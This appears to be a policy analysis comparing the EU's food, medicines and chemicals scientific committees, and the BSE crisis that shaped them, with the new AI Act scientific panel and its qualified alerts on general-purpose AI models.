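# EU scientific committees as precedents for expert oversight of AI: the record of EFSA, EMA and ECHA

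## How EU scientific committees turn evidence into advice

The European Union has relied for decades on committees of scientists to judge the safety of foods, pesticides, medicines and industrial chemicals. Three agencies organise much of this work. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food, animal feed and pesticides. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines, chiefly through its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP). The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has a Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) and a Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC). The agencies advise the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, which takes the binding decision, usually after representatives of national governments have voted on it.

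In June 2026 the Commission appointed a comparable body for artificial intelligence, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel advises on general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields and which other companies build into their products. It has been working for only a few months, whereas the record of the older committees includes decades of opinions, audits and lawsuits. That record may help predict whether the new panel will give independent advice and whether the Commission will act on it. How much it helps depends largely on what the older committees do, and their jobs are quite different.

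EU law separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the scientific judgement of what harm something may cause, how likely the harm is and under what exposure. EFSA's web page *External experts* defines it in four steps. For a fungicide on apples, assessors would ask whether the substance can damage the liver (hazard identification), at what dose the damage begins (hazard characterisation) and how much of the substance people eat (exposure assessment), then combine the answers (risk characterisation). Risk management is the choice of what to do about the risk, and it weighs the science against costs, values and law. Officials might ban the fungicide, limit the residue, or accept a small risk because growers have no better alternative.

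An opinion is a scientific committee's formal written conclusion, which the Commission must usually consider but need not follow. Comitology is the procedure in which representatives of the member states vote on the Commission's draft implementing decisions. A single file can therefore go to both a committee of scientists, who write the opinion, and a committee of officials, who vote on behalf of their governments.

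### A pesticide at EFSA

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in the EU first needs approval for its active substance, the ingredient that kills the weed, insect or fungus. Under EFSA's *Risk Assessment of Pesticides* (2026), the internal procedure in force since 25 February 2026, the company submits a dossier of studies and names the member state it is applying to. That country's authority becomes the rapporteur, which leads the drafting of the assessment. The applicant for a new substance therefore picks its lead assessor, though sometimes it has few to choose from. In a 2025 proposal that the campaign group PAN Europe reproduces, the Commission says that some applicants for biological pest controls have trouble finding any rapporteur because some member states have too few specialists.

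The rapporteur first checks the studies in the dossier against a database where the company had to register them beforehand. This makes it harder for the company to leave out a study with an unwelcome result. EFSA publishes the non-confidential part of the dossier and invites comments. The rapporteur then has 12 months to write a draft assessment report, or up to 18 if it needs more information from the company. EFSA invites comments on the draft from the public, the company, the other member states, the Commission and ECHA. Its staff sort through the replies with the rapporteur. If data are missing, the process pauses and the company has 90 days to supply them. The rapporteur then has 60 days to revise its report. If disputed points remain, experts from the member states meet to discuss them.

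EFSA staff draft the result, which the agency calls a conclusion. They send the draft to the rapporteur and then to the other member states for comment, and amend it where they see reason to. The head of the EFSA unit, or a delegate, approves the final text.

No panel votes at any point in this procedure. EFSA has standing panels of outside scientists, which adopt its scientific opinions and write guidance, including on pesticides, but agency staff working with national experts produce the conclusions on individual active substances. In any comparison with AI, EFSA's record on particular pesticides is therefore much stronger evidence about a network of public authorities than about how a panel of independent academics behaves.

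*Who assesses pesticides in the EU?*, an older EFSA guide for the public, leaves the final steps to the Commission and the member states. The Commission proposes a decision, a committee of member-state representatives votes on it, and the Commission then approves or rejects the substance. Approval takes a qualified majority, according to the pesticide maker Bayer. Under the EU's general voting rule, that means 55% of the member states with 65% of the population. National authorities still decide which products containing the substance farmers in their country may use. *Approval process*, an account by the Dutch pesticide authority Ctgb, describes the standard division of labour, in which EFSA assesses the risk and the Commission and the member states manage it.

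### A medicine at EMA

For medicines, a committee is in charge of the scientific assessment from start to finish, and the company again supplies the evidence. Under the procedure in EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, two CHMP members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead teams that assess the evidence independently. Peer reviewers from the CHMP check both teams' reasoning, and members of the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) review the company's plan for limiting and monitoring the medicine's risks once patients are taking it. The two assessments then become one report, which the CHMP adopts by day 120 together with a list of questions for the company.

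EMA counts only "active" days, so the clock stops while the company prepares its answers, usually for three months. The teams assess the replies, and the committee adopts an updated report by day 180. It usually has more questions at this point, and the clock stops again for about a month. If the committee still has major objections, the company can appear before it in person. Members can also consult outside specialists, doctors and patients. The CHMP adopts an opinion by day 210, recommending whether the Commission should authorise the medicine and under what conditions. Including the pauses, the assessment takes around a year.

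Committees adopt most opinions by consensus. Where members cannot agree, the majority view becomes the opinion, and EMA publishes the dissenting views with the names of the members who hold them. EFSA's pesticide peer review records dissent by country, so it lists Sweden rather than any individual scientist as disagreeing with the majority on whether glyphosate causes cancer. A company has 15 days after receiving an opinion to ask the CHMP to re-examine it. A new rapporteur and co-rapporteur then review the contested points for up to 60 active days, but the company cannot submit new data.

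EMA sends the opinion to the Commission and to a standing committee of member-state representatives. The Commission grants or refuses the authorisation within 67 days of receiving the opinion, according to EUPATI's *5. EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)*, part of a course for patients. A company granted authorisation may sell the medicine in every member state and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

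Parts of this procedure will change under a reform of EU medicines law published on 3 December 2026, most of which applies from December 2028 (Infosalus, *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*). EMA will then have 180 days for an assessment instead of 210. It will also cut its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, keeping the CHMP and PRAC, and give patients and health professionals more seats. The new regulation replaces the 2004 regulation under which the CHMP has built its track record (Loyens & Loeff, *EU Pharma Package Approved*, 2026).

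### A restriction at ECHA

A restriction is a limit or ban on making, selling or using a chemical under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation. The substance is usually on the market already, and a public authority has to make the case against it, whereas the procedures for pesticides and medicines start with a company asking for permission. ECHA itself made such a case in January 2021, when it proposed to restrict lead in hunting ammunition and fishing tackle.

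ECHA requires each proposal to meet criteria in an annex to REACH, and RAC and SEAC check that it does before they start work. Slides in the ToxicDocs archive give the usual timetable for the process: a six-month consultation on the proposal, evaluation by the two committees, and a further 60-day consultation on SEAC's draft opinion, taking about 14 months in all. The slides describe the Commission and the member states as the committees' "client".

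RAC evaluates the risk to people and the environment. SEAC evaluates the restriction's costs and benefits to society, taking into account whether alternatives exist. ECHA therefore does not fit neatly into the standard division between risk assessment and risk management, in which officials consider costs when they make the decision. The Commission still decides, but it first receives a formal expert opinion on costs and benefits, which EFSA and the CHMP do not provide.

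How long this takes depends heavily on the breadth of the proposal. On lead, RAC adopted its opinion and SEAC agreed a draft by June 2022, about 17 months after ECHA's proposal, according to ECHA's *Highlights from June RAC and SEAC meetings* (2022). The proposal on PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting compounds used in products from textiles to electronics, has taken far longer. The ToxicDocs slides gave 13 January 2023 as its expected date. ECHA released RAC's final opinion and SEAC's draft on 26 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026). Both committees supported an EU-wide restriction with exemptions for specific uses. SEAC could not judge whether the restriction was proportionate in several sectors, including military uses and technical textiles, because their evaluation had not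 advanced far enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). SEAC planned to finish by the end of 2026, nearly four years after the expected proposal date.

Once both opinions are final, the Commission drafts an amendment to the annex of REACH that lists all restrictions. Member states discuss and vote on it in the REACH Committee, as Mondaq describes, and the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers then scrutinise it. A separate restriction on the use of PFAS in firefighting foams has already completed this process, and the Commission adopted it in October 2025, according to ChemLinked.

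### Who sits on the committees, and who puts them there

EFSA recruits its scientific panel members by open call every five years, with the next call due in 2029. Scientists apply in their own name, and no government nominates them. EFSA has eleven panels of 11 to 21 experts each. A Scientific Committee of the eleven panel chairs and six other experts sits above the panels, develops common methods and keeps the panels' opinions consistent.

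The CHMP is in effect a committee of regulators with scientific training. Each EU member state appoints one member and an alternate after consulting EMA's Management Board, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The committee elects its own chair and may add up to five co-opted members where it lacks expertise, for instance in biostatistics. Terms run for three years and are renewable. Members represent their national medicines authorities, and 27 of the 30 state appointees listed in EMA's *CHMP members* give a national agency, a ministry or a public health office as their affiliation or address. The other three, the Italian, Lithuanian and Slovenian members, work at universities or a university hospital. All five co-opted members also come from national authorities.

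RAC and SEAC combine the two approaches. Under REACH Online's *Article 85*, member states nominate candidates, and ECHA's Management Board appoints one or two from each state that nominated any. Each committee may co-opt up to five more members, and members also serve renewable three-year terms. RAC had 53 members in March 2020, including one the board was about to appoint, according to ECHA's *Committee appointments* (2020). An ECHA employee chairs RAC.

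Unlike their counterparts at the CHMP, RAC's members sit in a personal capacity as scientists, as ECHA's *Annex 4 RAC Background Paper* makes clear. A member who owes no loyalty to the home authority when voting may still depend on it for the staff and working hours the job takes. REACH obliges member states to give the people they nominate adequate scientific and technical support, and ECHA has asked states to commit to this in writing.

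### The AI panel and the test of a good precedent

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, provides for the new panel. Its 60 members advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They can also vote to send the Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model. The Commission selected the members, with no more than three nationals of any one country and with attention to gender balance. They serve in a personal capacity for a renewable term of 24 months. Most work in academia, and others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel's composition most resembles that of an EFSA standing panel and least resembles that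 of the CHMP.

To be a useful precedent, an older committee should have had a similar membership and task, worked under similar pressures, and produced an outcome that outsiders can observe.

The AI panel's task is closer to RAC's than to the CHMP's. The CHMP answers one question about one product before it goes on sale, and the company must supply the evidence to get an authorisation. The AI panel does not license anything, and its warnings may concern a model that millions of people already use. Similarly, RAC's members must often judge a substance that industry depends on.

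The pressures on expert oversight look more alike. In each field, the makers of a product hold much of the evidence about it and could lose a great deal of money from an unfavourable opinion, and they would often like to hire the specialists who could check that evidence. The comparison is weaker on timing, because a fungicide remains the same molecule throughout a three-year assessment, while an AI developer may replace its model twice in that period.

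It is fairly easy to check whether the Commission followed an opinion on a medicine, because both the opinion and the decision are public, but it is much harder to tell whether the opinion was right. If a medicine that the CHMP endorsed harms patients, the mistake will probably come to light. If the committee wrongly advises against a good medicine, nobody in the EU takes it, so there may be little evidence of the mistake. Warnings about AI models will raise the same difficulty. When a developer changes a model after an alert and nothing bad happens, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the panel prevented an accident or raised a false alarm.

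## What the founding rules give each committee and the AI panel

The law that sets up a scientific committee determines who picks its members, whether they can open an inquiry themselves and whether the Commission must answer them. EFSA's founding law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002). LawPlayer, a legal website, reproduces its original wording. Regulation 726/2004 governs EMA and the CHMP, and REACH governs RAC and SEAC. The AI Act outlines the rules for the AI panel, mainly in Articles 68 and 90 to 92, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds most of the detail.

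*Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) amended EFSA's founding law and extended panel members' terms from three years to five. The table gives the 2004 rules for the CHMP because most of the new medicines regulation applies only from December 2028.

| | EFSA panels | CHMP (EMA) | RAC and SEAC (ECHA) | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | EFSA's Management Board, on a proposal from the Executive Director | Each member state, after consulting EMA's Management Board | ECHA's Management Board, from member states' nominees | The Commission, after an open call |
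| Secretariat | EFSA staff | EMA staff | ECHA staff | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, both part of the Commission |
| Term | Five years, renewable | Three years, renewable | Three years, renewable | Two years, renewable |
| Own-initiative work | Yes | No: works on applications and requests | No: works on proposals and requests | Yes, including qualified alerts |
| Access to company data | The company's dossier, where a product law requires one | The applicant's dossier and its answers to questions | Data that companies register with ECHA, and consultation replies | Through the AI Office, if a third of members agree |
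| Voting | Majority of members | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | Majority of members for an alert |
| Published dissent | Always | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons | No rule |
| Publication of opinions | Immediately after adoption | Yes, without confidential business data | Without delay | Yes, with exceptions for secrets; no express rule for alerts |
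| Commission must explain a departure | Not under the founding law; yes for GM food | Yes | Yes, for restrictions | No |

### How close the panel is to the Commission

EFSA is a legal person and can bring court cases. The board that appoints its panel members includes representatives of every member state, the Commission, the European Parliament, civil society and the food chain, according to EFSA's *New Management Board takes office* (2026). Commission staff may attend panel meetings and clarify points if the panel invites them to, but under the 2002 text they "shall not seek to influence discussions". The panels choose their own chairs.

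The AI panel is much closer to the institution it advises. The Commission decides how many experts to appoint after consulting the AI Board, where representatives of the member states sit. It selects the experts, appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and assigns members to tasks after consulting the chair. The panel votes on its own rules of procedure, but its secretariat, which consists of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's in-house science service), must propose and agree to them. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality.

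Two provisions, however, give the AI panel's members some independence. Article 68, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone. The Implementing Regulation lets them start work on an alert, or on any of the panel's other tasks, "at any time" and on their own initiative. The CHMP has no comparable freedom. It gives opinions on the applications that companies file, and on other scientific questions when EMA's Executive Director or the Commission asks. RAC, too, waits for a dossier or a request. On paper, the AI panel therefore has more say over its agenda than the CHMP or RAC, but less control over its chair, staff and procedures than an EFSA panel.

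### What 60 members can do, and how many it takes

At least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, the three non-EU countries in the European Economic Area (EEA). With 60 members, that means at least 48. Each of the 30 countries should have at least one national on the panel, if it has suitable applicants and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs.

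Most of the panel's work is advice. It can help the AI Office develop tests of what models can do, and advise on whether a model counts as one "with systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. National authorities that police AI products can also get the panel's help, but they have to apply through the AI Office. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the help is necessary and proportionate, and must explain any refusal to the authority.

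The panel's stronger powers are to seek information from a company and to issue an alert. For example, some members might read outside test results suggesting that a newly released model can break into corporate networks without human help, and want to see the developer's own safety tests. The panel cannot demand those tests itself, but Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand them at the panel's request.

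The request has to come from a rapporteur. The Commission appoints the rapporteur from the panel for a particular task, usually with two contributors. The rapporteur needs the backing of a third of the members (20 of 60) and must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the company's trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions.

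If the Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the company. The company must supply the information and can face a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

Only the panel's rapporteur and contributors can see the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how the team will keep them safe. If the Office still foresees a risk to security or confidentiality, it can withhold the documents.

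This could cause trouble when the panel votes on an alert, which needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. If the case for an alert rests on the developer's internal tests, at least 28 of those votes must come from members who have not seen the tests. Every member signs a declaration of confidentiality, but the Implementing Regulation does not settle how much the three who have seen the tests may tell the others. The CHMP avoids most of this difficulty because the whole committee adopts the assessment of the company's evidence.

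Any panel member can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but without a fee, because the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Only a rapporteur can ask for company documents, and the Commission appoints the rapporteurs. Members who start an alert themselves may therefore have to rely on public evidence unless the Commission agrees to appoint one of them as rapporteur.

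### From an alert to an investigation

The panel has been able to issue alerts since 2 August 2026, when the provision entered into force, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The Commission had announced the names of the panel's members two months earlier. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

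A model that breaks into networks would fall under the first ground. The second covers a model that may have escaped the stricter rules. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations). The Commission can also place a model there by decision, based on factors such as its size and number of users. If an alert leads to that decision, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

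"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard of proof, and the alert only has to identify a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. A majority is harder to get, because it is counted from all members rather than those who take part, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Even if the panel had the maximum of 12 members from outside the EU and the EEA, and all of them supported an alert, it would still need 19 more votes. The panel's rules of procedure could make a majority easier to reach, because they may allow a silence procedure, in which a member who does not object by a deadline normally counts as agreeing.

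Once the alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to act on it or close it. It can act under Articles 91 to 93, which let the Commission demand information, test the model or ask the company to take measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. The decision can take longer than two weeks if the Office asks the panel for more information, which it may do at any time before deciding, because the alert does not count as complete until the panel answers. EMA's clock also stops for questions, but there the committee asks them and the company answers, usually with a commercial reason to do so quickly.

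Testing is the most intrusive follow-up step short of corrective measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model for systemic risks after consulting the AI Board, "in particular following a qualified alert". The Commission can request the source code and access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means. It may appoint panel members to run the tests on its behalf, but the panel itself cannot order an evaluation.

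*Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. A preamble can help to interpret an article but cannot turn a permission into a duty, so the Office does not have to act on an alert.

### Dissent

All three older systems publish dissenting views. EFSA must record minority opinions and include them whenever it publishes an opinion. EFSA's *Implementing Rule of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* has separate articles on minority opinions and on the confidentiality of individual views at meetings. The CHMP publishes dissent under Regulation 726/2004, which also requires the grounds for each divergent position. Article 85 of REACH likewise requires minority positions to be published with their reasons.

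The rules on the AI panel do not mention dissent. They require the panel to regulate voting in its rules of procedure, which must be public, but not to record or publish minority views or even the number of votes. The AI Office could publish the panel's advice on classifying a model without readers knowing whether 60 members agreed or 29 objected. The panel can add these requirements to its rules of procedure if the secretariat agrees, since the list of subjects those rules must cover is not exhaustive.

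The bodies also differ in what they may withhold from publication. EFSA keeps company information confidential where this is justified, but under the 2002 text it may never withhold an opinion's conclusions on foreseeable health effects. The AI panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations "without undue delay", except where this would disclose business secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". That exception can apply to any safety finding. If the panel concluded that a model helps people make weapons, the Commission might have good reason to withhold the details, but the Regulation does not require it to release even the conclusion.

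### When the Commission must explain itself

Three of the older laws require the Commission to explain a departure from scientific advice. Article 10 of Regulation 726/2004 requires it to attach a detailed explanation if its draft decision on a medicine differs from EMA's opinion. Article 73 of REACH imposes a similar duty when a restriction does not take the opinions of ECHA's committees into account. Article 7 of Regulation 1829/2003 requires an explanation when a draft decision on genetically modified food is not in line with EFSA's opinion.

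Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation contains no such duty. If the AI Office decides against any measure, "it shall close the qualified alert", and it need not give reasons to the public or the panel. The AI Board might not hear of the alert either, because the Office has to inform it only about measures, and closing an alert is not one.

However, the Commission must decide on an application for a medicine, and it sends its explanation to the member states with the draft decision. An alert is only a request for the Office to look into something. This makes an alert more like an opinion that EFSA issues on its own initiative, which Regulation 178/2002 does not oblige the Commission to answer. The older committees are not entitled to an explanation for every product, either. Under the pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, the Commission must take EFSA's conclusion into account when it drafts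 its decision, but has no separate duty to explain a departure from it.

The more important difference is that EFSA publishes its opinions immediately, including those nobody requested. If the Commission ignores one, journalists, companies and members of the European Parliament can notice and ask why. They may never see an alert from the AI panel. The duty to publish covers "opinions or recommendations", and although an alert is arguably a kind of recommendation, the Regulation generally treats alerts separately. Outsiders could request an alert under the EU's general access-to-documents law, but they would have to know or guess that it exists, and that law has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

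The omission also looks odd next to the rest of the Regulation. The Office must give reasons when it refuses to ask a company for documents, and when it refuses a national authority's request for help. Closing an alert could matter much more than either refusal. Confidentiality does not explain withholding the reasons from the panel, because its members have all signed confidentiality declarations. It might justify withholding them from the public, since news of an alert could hurt a company whose model turns out to be harmless. The panel can send a new alert with better evidence, but it may not know which part of the first one failed to persuade the Office.

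### What changed after the draft

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, raised several of these points while the Regulation was still a draft. In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), FLI objected to the draft's requirement of a qualified majority for an alert. Since an alert does not oblige the Commission to act, FLI considered the threshold needlessly high and feared deadlock over evidence of real risks. It asked for a simple majority, which the final text requires. If "qualified majority" meant two-thirds, an alert would have needed 40 votes instead of 31. Others may have made the same request, so FLI's feedback may not have caused the change.

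FLI had less success with its two proposals on publicity, neither of which is in the final Regulation. It wanted the secretariat to publish alerts after removing any information that would identify the model or its developer, which would have dealt with much of the concern about harming a company unfairly. It also wanted the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision on each alert, whether or not it acted, while protecting trade secrets.

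The Commission partly accepted some of FLI's requests on smaller matters. FLI opposed filling vacancies from a reserve list, because the best available specialists might have changed since the original call. The final text keeps the list but allows a new call "where necessary". FLI also wanted the panel to consult civil society, academia and industry whenever it prepared an opinion or alert. The Regulation makes this optional. The chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing if at least three members want one. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, but it need not publish the agenda and minutes, as FLI had requested.

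FLI proposed that the rapporteur and contributors keep access to company documents until 30 days after the task ends. The final text requires only that access be limited in time, and allows the Office to extend it for good reason. With a short limit, the rapporteur and contributors could lose access before the Office asks follow-up questions about an alert.

These texts set out what each committee may do, but its practice can be quite different. EFSA's 2002 regulation, read alone, would suggest that its panel for plant protection products votes on each pesticide, but the panel does not. The AI panel's rules would similarly allow the AI Office to reply carefully to every alert or to close them all without replying. The rules also don't show whether 20 members will ever agree to ask a company for its files, or whether the explanations that the medicines law requires address the science or only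 restate the decision.

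## The BSE inquiries and the separation of assessment from decision

The rules that separate EFSA from the Commission came out of a crisis over British beef. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in cattle in the United Kingdom in 1986. It spread mainly through feed containing the remains of infected animals. On 20 March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. A week later the Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef. By December there were 15 known cases of the new variant, 14 of them in the UK, according to the European Commission's *A European initiative on transmissible spongiform encephalopathies* (1996).

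### How the advice on BSE failed

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, the first in its history to complete its work, as Mann reported in *Euro MPs pull no punches in BSE inquiry* (1997). Manuel Medina Ortega, a Spanish Socialist, wrote its report, which Parliament debated in February 1997.

Much of the criticism concerned two committees that dealt with animal disease. The Scientific Veterinary Committee was made up of scientists who advised the Commission, and the Standing Veterinary Committee was made up of national officials who voted on the Commission's proposals. The Commission's agriculture department, DG VI, organised the scientific advice and also managed the beef market, which would suffer if consumers became afraid to eat beef.

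*Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* (Szawlowska, 2004) reports Medina Ortega's findings that British officials sat on both committees and that "British thinking" greatly influenced the Commission's decisions. He also found that the committees worked under intense political pressure, and that the Commission had misled the public, national authorities and the other EU institutions. Just Food's *UK caused BSE fiasco says EU Parliament* reports that five of the nine members of the scientific committee were British, as were the Commission official who took the notes and, usually, the chair.

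A British majority was understandable, because most of the infected cattle were in Britain and British vets had the most experience of the disease. But it meant that the country with the most to lose from an export ban supplied most of the scientists who judged the danger. Other governments seem to have accepted this. The Irish Times' *MacSharry to appear at BSE inquiry* reports that Jan Hanssen, a former Dutch member of the Standing Veterinary Committee, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues had believed the UK had the best record on animal health and had "full confidence" in it. Ray MacSharry, agriculture commissioner from 1989 to 1993, denied any cover-up and said that the Scientific Veterinary Committee had unanimously approved everything he did. His own department ran that committee, which weakens his defence.

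Politicians who had their own quarrel with the Commission wrote the report, and some of its evidence was open to dispute. Medina Ortega told Parliament that the Commission had agreed to lift the embargo on British gelatine because Britain threatened to use its veto. Jacques Santer, the Commission's president, replied that the embargo was still total, according to the parliamentary tracking website Parltrack. The British agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, rejected the charge that his government had blackmailed the EU, The Independent reported. The final report found "misdemeanours and failures" by both the Commission and the British government, according to The Independent's *EU to seek pounds 1bn refund from Britain over BSE crisis*. The facts about who sat on the committees and who organised them are better established than the claims about motives, and the later reforms dealt mostly with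 the committees' membership and organisation.

### From the farm department to an agency

Parliament gave the Commission until the end of 1997 to reform its procedures or face censure, according to The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*. The Commission dissolved its main scientific committees and moved their staff to DG XXIV, the department for consumer protection. *A European Food and Public Health Authority* (James, Kemper and Pascal, 1999) gives the best account of what this changed.

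The old committees had worked inside the departments for agriculture and industry. Companies often asked the officials there for meetings, and sent them position papers before and after the scientists met. The officials passed on only some of these papers. James and colleagues presume that they did this to protect the scientists from pressure, but it also let officials responsible for an industry choose which of its arguments the scientists saw. DG XXIV had until then dealt mainly with consumers' economic interests, and it did not manage the beef market.

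The European Commission recruited new experts through an open competition between June and September 1997 and made them declare their financial interests. Eight specialised committees worked under a Scientific Steering Committee of 16 members. Emma Bonino, the commissioner for consumer policy, announced the steering committee that autumn. Her stated aims, according to the EU news archive European Sources Online, were excellent members, independence and transparent advice.

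The *Second BSE follow-up report* states that the new committees adopted 18 opinions on BSE in their first year, and that these often became the basis for EU law. It also found that the EU had not always given the committees' recommendations proper consideration. The European Commission later declared that the committees' independence and excellence were "widely accepted", and noted that the World Health Organization referred to their opinions almost routinely. This is some evidence of the committees' quality, though it comes from the Commission, which ran them.

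James, Kemper and Pascal were less satisfied, although they belonged to the Scientific Steering Committee. The head of DG XXIV had asked them in May 1999 to review the new system, and they concluded that it made only a modest contribution to public confidence. The committees could not demand data from other Commission departments, some of which had asked for questions to be worded in a way that prejudged the answer. The public could read the opinions online but could not find out what the Commission then did with them.

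The scientists also had to assume that every safety control worked perfectly, because inspection results did not reach them. A committee might have found beef safe provided that slaughterhouses removed the brain and spinal cord, for instance, without knowing how many did. James and colleagues thought this gave people a theoretical estimate of the risk when they wanted to know the real one.

The Commission had asked the three scientists to compare four arrangements. They rejected leaving the committees inside a department. They also doubted that an independent service under a single commissioner would be enough, because short-term political demands could still override public concerns. They thought a standard EU agency, such as the one for medicines, was too closed and too dependent on the member states.

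They preferred a body like the EU's new anti-fraud office, whose director takes no instructions from any government or institution. A board of nine would run the authority but could not veto a scientific opinion. The authority would cover public health and the environment as well as food, and it would be in Brussels because its scientists would need to talk to Commission officials almost daily.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) appeared a month later and proposed a narrower body, a European Food Authority, which would give advice while existing institutions kept the power to regulate. According to a leaked copy quoted by The Western Producer, a Canadian farming newspaper, handing that power to an independent authority "could lead to an unwarranted dilution of democratic accountability". The Scientific Steering Committee supported an independent food authority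 but regretted that the Commission had missed the chance to create an authority covering all of public health. In its comments, which the Commission published, the committee warned that advice on related hazards would now come from different institutions.

The regulation that created EFSA followed in January 2002. Its preamble says that one purpose of the regulation is to give consumers and trading partners confidence in the science and in the independence of the institutions. EU leaders later chose to base the agency in Parma, in northern Italy. EFSA was therefore further from the Commission, in both remit and location, than James and colleagues had wanted.

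### The case for keeping assessment apart

The argument for separation is older than the BSE inquiry. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It set out four steps of risk assessment that closely resemble EFSA's. Congress had wanted to know whether a single scientific body should take over risk assessment from the regulatory agencies.

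The council worried that an official who already wanted to ban or allow a chemical might adjust the estimate of its danger to fit. It therefore recommended that agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from choosing what to do about it, and put each assessment in writing before deciding. But it advised against moving the assessors to a separate institution, since scientists who had little contact with regulators might deliver work that was late or of little use. The council's report usually gets the credit for the idea of separating assessment from decision, but the EU went further by giving assessment to a separate institution, EFSA.

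Separation also makes it easier to see who is responsible for a decision. If EFSA finds a food additive safe and governments ban it anyway, voters can tell that the governments chose to be cautious, and can ask them why. When assessment and decision were not clearly separated, MacSharry could defend his department's choices by presenting them as the scientists' verdict.

Separating risk assessment from risk management can also make it easier to avoid responsibility, however. If people fall ill, scientists can reply that they only described the risk, and officials that they only followed the scientific advice. James and colleagues found that the public had little interest in the distinction and often saw it as a way for different groups to pass the blame to one another.

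### Judgements inside the science

A more basic objection is that scientists cannot assess a risk without making value judgements. They have to decide which studies count, what to assume where there are no data and how much proof is enough. Erik Millstone and Patrick van Zwanenberg, who study science policy, have argued this mainly from the history of BSE.

The BSE chapter in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, describes what British officials knew in the late 1980s. As soon as vets diagnosed the first cases, officials realised that the disease might endanger people. But nobody knew how large the danger was, which tissues carried the infection, or whether there was a dose below which it was harmless. No test could reliably detect the infection in cattle that did not yet have symptoms.

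In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood told the British government that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. It added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. Another group could have seen the same gaps in the evidence and reported that it had no basis for calling the danger unlikely. The choice between those conclusions depends on whether one thinks it worse to alarm people needlessly or to reassure them wrongly, and more scientific evidence about BSE would not settle that question.

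A dispute between French and EU scientists ten years later shows the same thing. In 1998 the Commission agreed to let Britain export beef again under strict conditions, which Szawlowska lists. Each animal had to be between six and 30 months old at slaughter, with records tracing it to its mother and herd of origin. The mother had to have lived for at least six months after the birth without developing BSE. France's food safety agency advised against accepting the beef because its experts could not regard the risk as "totally overcome". The EU's Scientific Steering Committee examined the French opinion but saw no reason to change its mind, because the risk from British beef was at least comparable to that in other member states.

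Both groups may have been right. The French experts asked whether any risk remained, while the EU's experts asked whether British beef was more dangerous than the beef Europeans were already eating. Scientific evidence can help answer either question but cannot determine which one a government should ask. France kept its ban, and the Commission took France to court.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and law, reached a related conclusion in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of the scientists who advise American regulators on food, drugs and the environment. She found that advisers, officials and companies negotiated the boundary between science and policy case by case. This matters because once people agree to call a question scientific, elected politicians no longer decide it. In his foreword to a study of the EU's new food authority by the think tank Notre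 Europe, the former Commission president Jacques Delors similarly asked whether a clear line between advice and decision would be enough.

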